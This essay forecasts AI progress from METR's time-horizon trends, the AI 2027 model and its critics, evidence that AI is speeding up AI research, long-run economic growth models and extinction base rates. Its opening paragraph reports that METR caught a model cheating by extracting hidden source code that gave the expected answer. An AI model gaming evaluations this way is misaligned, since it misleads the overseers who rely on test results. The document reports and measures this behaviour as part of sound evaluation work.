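In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon is about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

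METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the same rate that the forum post *METR Time Horizons* found in METR's previous task set. Before 2024, the horizon had grown about threefold a year.

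### From one hour to a working month

The best public model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. Getting from there to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings:

7.4 × 7 months ≈ 52 months

7.4 × 4 months ≈ 30 months

The table compares these paths with some alternatives. For the linear trend, I assume the horizon keeps gaining 0.7 hours a year, the amount that seven-month doubling would have added in the year to March 2025. In the last two rows, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% more time than the one before in one row and 10% less in the other.

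| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Level persistence | 1 hour | Never |
| Linear trend | 2 hours | After about 240 years |
| Doubling every seven months | 7 hours | July 2029 |
| Doubling every four months | 32 hours | September 2027 |
| Doublings take 10% longer each time | 19 hours | August 2028 |
| Doublings take 10% less time each time | 96 hours | January 2027 |

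A working week is about 40 hours, so the four-month path came closest. The seven-month path was too low by a factor of more than five, and level persistence was too low by a factor of 40. Growth from one hour to 40 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 3.8 months.

However, METR measured the two ends of this comparison with different tasks, and the latest figure could be far off. If its error band were proportionally as wide as Opus 4.6's, it would run from about 18 to 220 hours. That range would include the last three rows of the table but not the first three. The measurements are therefore good evidence that growth has been faster than the seven-month trend, but they can't show whether growth is slowing, steady or still speeding up.

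Even if the doubling time returned to seven months, the forecast would not return to the old one. Tasks that take a working month are about two doublings from 40 hours, so AI would reach them in early 2028 at the slower rate and in mid-2027 at the faster one.

### How the same causes can bend the curve either way

A forecaster who assumes that the causes of progress will stay the same still has to choose among these curves, because the same link between inputs and progress produces different trends when the inputs grow at different rates. Suppose the horizon depends on effective computation, as defined in the Direct Approach model, and that growth in training computation and growth in software efficiency each contribute half of the seven-month trend. If companies could no longer increase training computation, total growth would halve and the horizon would double every 14 months. If AI did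 enough of the research to triple the pace of software progress, total growth would double and the doubling time would fall to 3.5 months. Going from a 40-hour horizon to one of a working month would take about 29 months in the first case and seven in the second.

Kwa and colleagues thought that automated AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computation could slow it. It could also slow because companies can't hire researchers at an ever-increasing rate and new ideas tend to get harder to find. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown once reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, takes up a sizeable share of computation. Companies could increase the computation used for reinforcement learning very quickly while its share was small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as their total computation.

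Whether automated research counts as a new regime depends on how the forecaster defines the inputs. If the model relates progress to the number of human researchers, the fitted relationship will no longer hold once AI does research. It can hold if the model instead uses total research labour, human and AI, even while that labour grows much faster.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project built a faster-than-exponential curve into the model behind *AI 2027*. The model forecasts when AI will be able to do the programming work of a leading AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. It starts from METR's trend. In about 45% of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In another 10%, each doubling takes 10% longer, and in the rest the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes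 10% less, the time needed for n doublings is

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10 × D × (1 − 0.9^n)

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 10 × D, however large n is. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The same kind of sum makes a damped trend level off, but here the time between doublings shrinks, so the forecast rises ever faster.

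In a separate step of the model, research speeds up as AI improves, so task length ends up growing faster than exponentially even in the simulations with a constant doubling time.

A critic writing as titotal objected that the model had very little empirical validation and that nothing in the data supported this particular curve. Titotal also showed that a graph the project shared on social media did not match the model's typical path.

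Eli Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He admitted that the graph was misleading, promised corrections and awarded titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. He also agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but defended the general shape. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because a system that can manage a century of work has few skills left to learn. He thought any such forecast needs parameters that nobody can yet measure, and that it is better to publish them than to leave them implicit. The updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of such a system by the end of 2027. Lifland thought that someone who rejected the built-in acceleration but accepted the rest should still put the chance above 10%.

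Another critic, Peter Johnson, found that the starting horizon hardly affected the accelerating simulations. This follows from the formula. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon takes about 22 months to grow from one hour to 167 hours, and 35 months if it starts at one second. Starting 3,600 times lower adds only 13 months, whereas it would add 47 if every doubling took four months. Lifland conceded that the model behaved unreasonably for very low starting points. He said the team would have expected much less acceleration if AI's horizon had actually been that low, so the assumption in effect depended on the current horizon.

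Johnson also suspected double counting. If AI-assisted research caused the faster growth in METR's data, that growth can't also be evidence that the trend accelerates without such help. Lifland regarded the two effects as separate and thought the model should include both.

The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* was too high at first. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when it came out in August 2025, and a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the *AI 2027* graph showed the horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year. But by late 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which draws on an investigation at Anthropic, AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

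### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found growth of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

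METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

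If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Progress comes from training computation and better software, and AI speeds up only the software. If software had contributed between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
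2. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. This brings her estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra stresses that all this is very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. She writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration becomes self-reinforcing.

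Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

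These accounts may not conflict as much as they seem to. The companies use different indexes, and Anthropic may be further ahead. AI could also contribute a great deal while progress stays steady, if, in line with Cotra's argument about easy ideas, its growing contribution only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. A steady index is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't helping, but good evidence that any help has not yet sped up progress at Google DeepMind.

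### Telling a new regime from noise

The tasks used to measure time horizons can also make the doubling time look shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would seem to speed up as they crossed the range from two to 30 minutes. This may account for some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but not for growth since March 2025, when the best model's time horizon was already an hour.

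Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the trend less than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the estimated lengths of those tasks too short compared with those of the easy tasks and could make the doubling time wrong.

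METR can run old and new models on the same tasks to test whether the faster doubling is an effect of the task set. The 80% horizon is another check, because it has historically tracked the 50% horizon. When the two diverged in 2026, some readers of *METR Time Horizons* took the divergence as a sign that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

Trends with four-month and seven-month doubling times also become easier to tell apart over time. After about nine months they differ by a factor of two, roughly the error in METR's better measurements. It takes almost two years for them to differ by a factor of 5.5, the distance from the estimate for Opus 4.6 to the top of its interval. An accelerating curve is harder to confirm, because doubling times would have to keep shrinking. A single change from seven months to four is equally consistent with one exponential trend followed by a faster one.

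None of these checks identifies the cause. To find it, forecasters need records of computation, staff and AI use, like those METR saw at Anthropic, and ideally experiments that vary the AI and hold everything else constant. If AI-driven research is the new regime, progress should stay fast at companies that use AI heavily, even when their computation grows no faster than before. Fast progress should also spread to other developers as their models catch up, but Google DeepMind's steady index does not yet show this.

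### Long tasks and real work

METR timed people who were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so a 40-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a week of an employee's work. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and that AI performance matched the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider between two and eight hours.

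METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on messy tasks had improved at a similar rate, which is evidence that the trend extends to messier work even though the level of performance is lower there. The follow-up on other domains likewise found exponential growth from different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

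For the November update, METR tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the real tasks.

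Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside the companies. The 80% horizon on the companies' real research work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolations for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. If real-work horizons were growing as fast as those on benchmarks, doubling every four months, they would trail the extrapolations by about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts, which would mean that the delay is getting longer.

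Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. The METR-style figures are conversions from benchmark indexes, not direct measurements. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and there are no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead.

Experiments with people doing actual research can avoid the conversion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, randomly assigned. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, with an easily measured goal, so it can't show how much the newer model would help with choosing what to research.

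## World economic growth to 2100

A model that finishes a week-long benchmark task may still add little to economic output. Forecasters use the record of economic growth to judge how AI could affect world output, but they have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then an economist at Open Philanthropy, collected estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The 2019 figure is $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. The table extends this record to 2100, and each row holds something different constant.

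| What stays the same | Output in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Output | $74tn |
| The yearly gain, about $1.9tn since 2000 | $230tn |
| Growth of 2.5% a year | $550tn |
| Growth of 3% a year | $810tn |
| Growth of 3.7% a year, the average since 2000 | $1,400tn |
| The effect of output on growth | Infinite by about 2080 |

Most long-run projections assume roughly constant growth or a gradual slowdown, and hardly anyone forecasts constant output. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) calls it reasonable to expect growth of 2.5% a year or less. Population growth is slowing, poorer countries will run out of technology to copy, and US output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820.

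The last row comes from a longer view. Over thousands of years growth has sped up as the economy has become larger, and a simple equation describes this:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is constant. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. If y₀ is output today, output after t years is

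y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. Because the exponent is negative, output is then infinite. The time this takes depends only on B and today's growth rate g:

years to infinity = 1 / (B × g)

If g is 3%, output becomes infinite after about 61 years. The next three doublings take roughly 19, 13 and 9 years, and as in the *AI 2027* model, infinitely many of these shrinking intervals fit into a finite time. The forecast assumes a simple form of regime persistence, because output and its growth rate change but the relation between them stays constant.

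In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to 2,000 years of population data. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The precise date was a joke, but the curve had fitted the data well up to 1960. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

### Constant growth also reaches a limit

Constant growth becomes absurd if it lasts long enough, which weakens the argument for preferring it on the grounds that infinite output is impossible. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that growth of 2% a year would multiply the economy by 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so every atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

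One objection is that people can value things more without using more matter. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answers on his blog, Cold Takes, that even if each atom already supported one person having a perfect year, another 1,200 years of 2% growth would require that person's year to be about 20 billion times better. *This can go on pt 1* replies that growth could slow greatly without ending. Even if an economy of today's size needed as many atoms as all human bodies contain, growth of 0.17% a year could last another 25,000 years.

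Karnofsky's argument shows that growth of a few per cent a year is a temporary phase, but not that the phase will end soon. The limit he describes is 8,200 years away, which gives no reason to expect the phase to end in this century rather than a later one. Karnofsky thinks it could end with growth slowing down, speeding up or collapsing.

### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can accelerate without approaching infinity. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, or modes, each far faster than the one before. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, revised the paper in 2000 and preferred a version with three modes.

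| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's account, a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Most such parts slow down once the rest of the economy limits them, but very occasionally one transforms the whole economy. A new mode may have to wait until the economy reaches a certain size or density. The date of 2020 for industry looks odd because Hanson's equation lets modes overlap. Farming displaced hunting fairly sharply, but the transition from farming to industry was very gradual because the two helped each other.

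Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next jump were similar, output would double every one to three weeks. A later abstract of Hanson's paper puts the doubling time in days. The date is harder to estimate. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as earlier eras did, the next transition would come between 2067 and 2120, but another way of counting gives 1976 or 1996.

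Two jumps between economic modes are very little evidence for the size of a third, or for whether there will be one. Hanson did test the models by using data up to 1900 to predict growth over the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, while a simple sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. The preferred model has since predicted too much growth. Its formula gives about 5.5% a year for 2020, the average of the farming rate, which is close to zero, and the industrial rate of 11%. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019.

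### Roodman's fitted curve

Roodman tested whether accelerating growth would still lead to infinite output if history had a large random element. He added random shocks to the growth equation, fitted it to output since 10,000 BCE and simulated thousands of histories. When the simulations start in 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 1527, though in a small sample one reached it before 3000 BCE and others had not by 5000 CE. When they start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. That chance is calculated assuming the equation is correct, so it doesn't measure how likely an explosion is.

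Roodman takes the curve seriously partly because ordinary growth theory can produce it. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output in a generation:

1. It invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4.
2. With four times the output, it can add four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, or threefold.
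3. Output therefore rises by 3 × 3, from 4 to 36.

Output grew fourfold in one generation and ninefold in the next. Robert Solow's standard model avoids this acceleration because it takes the growth of technology and labour as given. Solow assumed constant growth, and his model doesn't explain why technology should advance at a constant rate. Roodman also added natural resources that the economy uses up, and in that simulation output took off and then collapsed.

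The curve fits recent history badly. When Roodman refitted the model to the data before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and the four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations. Random shocks should not produce runs like these. Roodman's central curve passes close to the actual level of output in 2019 but is rising by about 6.4% a year at that point, so it reaches infinity in 2047. The same equation starting from 3% growth takes until about 2080. The curve puts output in 2026 at about $133 trillion, whereas growth of 3% a year since 2019 gives $91 trillion.

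The ancient figures are also weak. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400, and the next data point comes 5,000 years later. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the output series before then mostly reflects population. Much of the long acceleration in output therefore comes from accelerating population growth, and that acceleration ended in the 1960s.

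Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that such data make it hard to tell whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped from one mode to another. The difference matters for forecasts to 2100 because a continuous curve implies a date for the explosion, whereas under Hanson's account growth could stay near 3% for a long time before the next jump.

### Why the acceleration stopped

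A causal explanation of the slowdown would help to choose between the forecasts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers one. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and describes three ways to read the record:

- The standard story extends about 150 years of steady growth in income per person, roughly 2% a year in the richest countries.
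- The explosive story extends the acceleration. World growth took more than 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and about 500 to reach 3%, so it could reach 30% within decades.
- The ignorance story is that growth has risen before for reasons nobody fully understands, so we shouldn't rule out another rise.

Davidson thinks one mechanism can explain both the acceleration and the steady period. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. From about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as they became richer. Extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth stopped accelerating.

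Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five long-isolated regions as evidence for the mechanism. The regions' ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matches their ranking by level of technology in 1500. But five regions is a small sample, and differences in the plants and animals that people could domesticate may explain some of the technology ranking.

If the causes of past growth persist and AI changes little, growth should slow. New ideas are getting harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more researchers, and the supply of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth declines. Assuming that these causes persist therefore gives a lower forecast than assuming that the growth rate stays constant.

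AI that can replace workers would change the forecast without changing the mechanism. An economy can use its output to build more machines, so if machines do all the work, more output again means more labour and more ideas. A simplified equation shows how much depends on the returns to such investment. Let output be K^α, where K is the stock of machines, and suppose the economy invests a fixed share s of output in more of them. Then

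growth rate of K = s × K^(α − 1)

Growth fades as K rises if α is below 1, stays constant if α is exactly 1, and accelerates to infinity if α is above 1. Today α is below 1, because extra laptops are of little use without people to operate them. If AI replaces those people and also improves technology, α could rise above 1.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the explosion follows trivially from this choice of α, and that diminishing returns could easily keep α below 1. Davidson similarly complains that most theories of constant growth need some parameter to have exactly the right value. Both points are sound. The equation doesn't determine α, and nobody has data from an economy in which AI does most of the work.

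Growth could become very fast without accelerating forever. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that once AI has fully automated work, output growth could rise towards the growth rate of computing hardware, historically 20% to 30% a year. They assume that the economy can supply enough energy and other equipment, but acknowledge that electricity, cooling or limits on chip size could slow this growth.

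### Tasks that nobody automates

A few essential tasks could hold back an economy that automates everything else. If machines took over 90% of the work at no cost and all the workers moved to the remaining 10%, output could rise at most tenfold. Growth would average 4.7% a year if that rise took 50 years, and 26% if it took ten. In the ten-year case, a forecast of growth above 15% could come true before output reached that limit.

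Davidson lists other possible bottlenecks, including regulation, extracting raw materials, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. Against these, he notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, that some businesses grow by 30% a year, and that a single country willing to remove the obstacles might be enough. But China was catching up with richer countries, and a growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy. Davidson thinks it is less than 50% likely that a bottleneck prevents 30% growth, but says he spent very little time on the question.

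He estimates a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. He gets this by multiplying a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance above one-third that it leads to explosive growth. If such AI does not arrive, he expects growth to slow.

### Growth above 15% in the XPT

The XPT asked for the probability that world output in any year up to 2100 would be more than 15% above its previous peak. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes recoveries from slumps. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% and the experts' was 19%. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median was 3%, but the experts' fell to 10%. The change in respondents explains only a little of that drop, because the experts who completed the survey had given 16.9% in the tournament, according to Hadshar.

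World growth has not exceeded about 7% in living memory, so the base rate is zero. Laplace's rule of succession is one way to turn such a record into a probability. If something has not happened in n years, the rule gives the chance of it happening at least once in the next m years as

m / (n + m + 1)

For the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the rule gives a chance of 28% if we count the past 200 years, 3.8% if we count 2,000 and 0.6% if we count 12,000. Both the superforecasters and the experts could have used it to support their answers. The rule also treats all years alike, whereas in Davidson's account the chance depends on whether machines can replace workers.

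### Doubling world energy use in a year

A related question is whether world energy use will double within a single year before 2045. It appears to come from a separate pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The superforecasters' median probability was 0.35%. They cited low base rates, the difficulty of building so many power plants and the need for unlikely breakthroughs, such as fusion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that the experts' medians were above 18% for all four extreme events in the study, including the doubling of energy use.

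A critic of the superforecasters reasoned from physical limits instead. A solar panel on Earth takes at most one or two years to generate the energy used to make it. A panel in space would receive about eight times as much light, and manufacturers still use more than a thousand times the theoretical minimum energy to make a panel. Robots that turned asteroids into solar panels and more robots could therefore double the energy supply in less than a year, even if they were very inefficient. The critic put the probability closer to 50%.

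This argument provides good evidence that such growth is physically possible, but little evidence about whether anyone will build the robots by 2045. Solar capacity on Earth is about 2,800 GW and provides 8% of electricity, so doubling the electricity supply in one year with solar alone would require adding about 35,000 GW, more than 60 times the additions the IEA expects for 2026. Even if solar capacity kept growing at its past rate of 29% a year until it supplied nearly all energy, total energy supply would then grow by 29% a year, not 100%.

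The superforecasters' base rate has a different weakness. It comes from a world in which people build the power plants, so it is a reasonable guide if that continues until 2045, but of little use if robots build them instead. Metaculus forecasters considered a less extreme event, energy use exceeding the previous record by 30%. In a 2024 version of Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%*, their median date was 2082, but only 39 people had answered and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2040 to 2196.

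The pilot also found that the two groups agreed fairly well about AI itself. The experts gave a 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 if AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, and the superforecasters gave 18%. But when METR asked them to assume this acceleration had happened, they still disagreed about energy and disasters. The pilot had 18 participants, so these numbers are only suggestive.

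A much larger study of the US economy found the same pattern. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

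Both forecasts are far below 15%, even though the scenario includes most of the conditions that Davidson's explosion requires. Disagreement over AI's future capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the economists' reasons for their forecasts include ageing populations, trade wars and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. The argument from precedent depends on the causes of growth staying roughly the same, which people who expect AI to replace labour deny.

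### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case that these causes will persist. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but to take decades.

They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the process by which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after firms had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, testing and regulation delay adoption further.

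Narayanan and Kapoor apply regime persistence to adoption. They assume that organisations will keep absorbing new tools at roughly the speed that people, laws and experience allow. Their view doesn't require AI capabilities to stagnate, so METR's rising time horizons are not by themselves evidence against it. Naam's finding that horizons on companies' own research tasks lag far behind benchmark extrapolations fits their view well.

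Davidson's models instead hold constant how output responds to labour, capital and ideas. If AI can do all the work that people do, it can also redesign production lines, write safety cases and manage new firms. Growth would not depend on slow companies adapting, because competitors staffed by AI could replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples can't rule this out, since people did the adapting in all of them.

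But some delays do not come from a shortage of labour. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many AI researchers analyse it, and a legislature may have no deadline for changing a law. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the usual delay is work that AI could do and how much is waiting. If adoption normally takes 40 years and half of that is work that AI could do almost instantly, about 20 years remain. Davidson names many of the same obstacles as Narayanan and Kapoor but thinks they are less likely to be decisive.

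### Effects on output so far

Current economic data show only a small effect from AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (9 November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%. The investment is enormous, but most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

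These figures mostly measure what companies spend on building AI, while the forecasts for 2100 depend on what AI will produce. Investment can add to output this year even if the data centres prove useless. Productivity can also stay low at first even if a technology later becomes important, as happened with electricity. Some economists in the 2026 survey expected such a delay because money is moving into computation before the gains appear.

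The evidence counts slightly against an explosion, since small effects now are more likely if AI is a normal technology than if it is about to transform the economy. Suppose the chance of seeing effects this small in 2026 is 95% if growth never explodes and 80% if it explodes later in the century. Someone who began with a 10% probability of explosive growth should then lower it to about 8.6%. Effects this small would be much less likely if growth were going to explode by 2030, so they count more strongly against an explosion that soon. Davidson likewise took the absence of unusual growth in economic statistics in 2021 as a reason to doubt an explosion within about 20 years, but as only weak evidence about later decades.

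Observing the feedback itself would be more informative. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is early evidence of a loop from AI to ideas, but only within one industry. For the whole economy to follow Davidson's mechanism, AI would also have to build the chip factories, power plants and robots that produce more AI, and people still do most of that work.

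## Human extinction from AI by 2100

Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters can only extrapolate a record of survival, whereas for world output they have a record of growth. A forecaster who assumes that levels persist would predict that humans will still exist in 2100, as they have for the past 200,000 to 300,000 years.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to work out how high the yearly risk from natural causes could be. They did not add up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on, because any such list could leave something out. Instead they assumed that all natural causes together produce the same extinction rate μ every year. The chance of surviving t years is then

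chance of survival = e^(−μ × t)

The higher the rate, the less likely it is that humans would have lasted this long. One of their tests rejects any rate that gives less than a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years:

e^(−μ × 200,000) = 0.1, so μ = 2.3 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

That is about 1 in 87,000 a year. A more cautious test rejects only rates that would give survival a one-in-a-million chance. The record can also start with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago. The last column of the table converts each yearly ceiling into a risk over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100.

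| Length of record | Chance of surviving it at the ceiling | Ceiling on yearly risk | Ceiling on risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | One in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.56% |
| 200,000 years | 10% | 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 million years | 10% | 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% |

Laplace's rule of succession gives a central estimate, rather than an upper bound, of 0.04% for the probability of human extinction in the next 78 years, given 200,000 years without one.

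Survivorship bias could make these ceilings too low, because only a species that has survived can do the calculation, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest model, where science can arise by chance in any year, the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have a short history, whereas humans have a long one. The ceilings fail only if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years to develop. The researchers find this implausible, partly because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

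The ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, which excludes AI. Under the formula, a short record rules out few extinction rates. By 2022, humans had lived with nuclear weapons for 77 years, which at the 10% test is consistent with an extinction rate of up to 3% a year, or a 90% risk by 2100. For AI that is more capable than people, t is zero. The chance of surviving zero years is 100% whatever the rate, so the record rules out no extinction rate.

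Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, then by his estimate the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the highest ceiling in the table.

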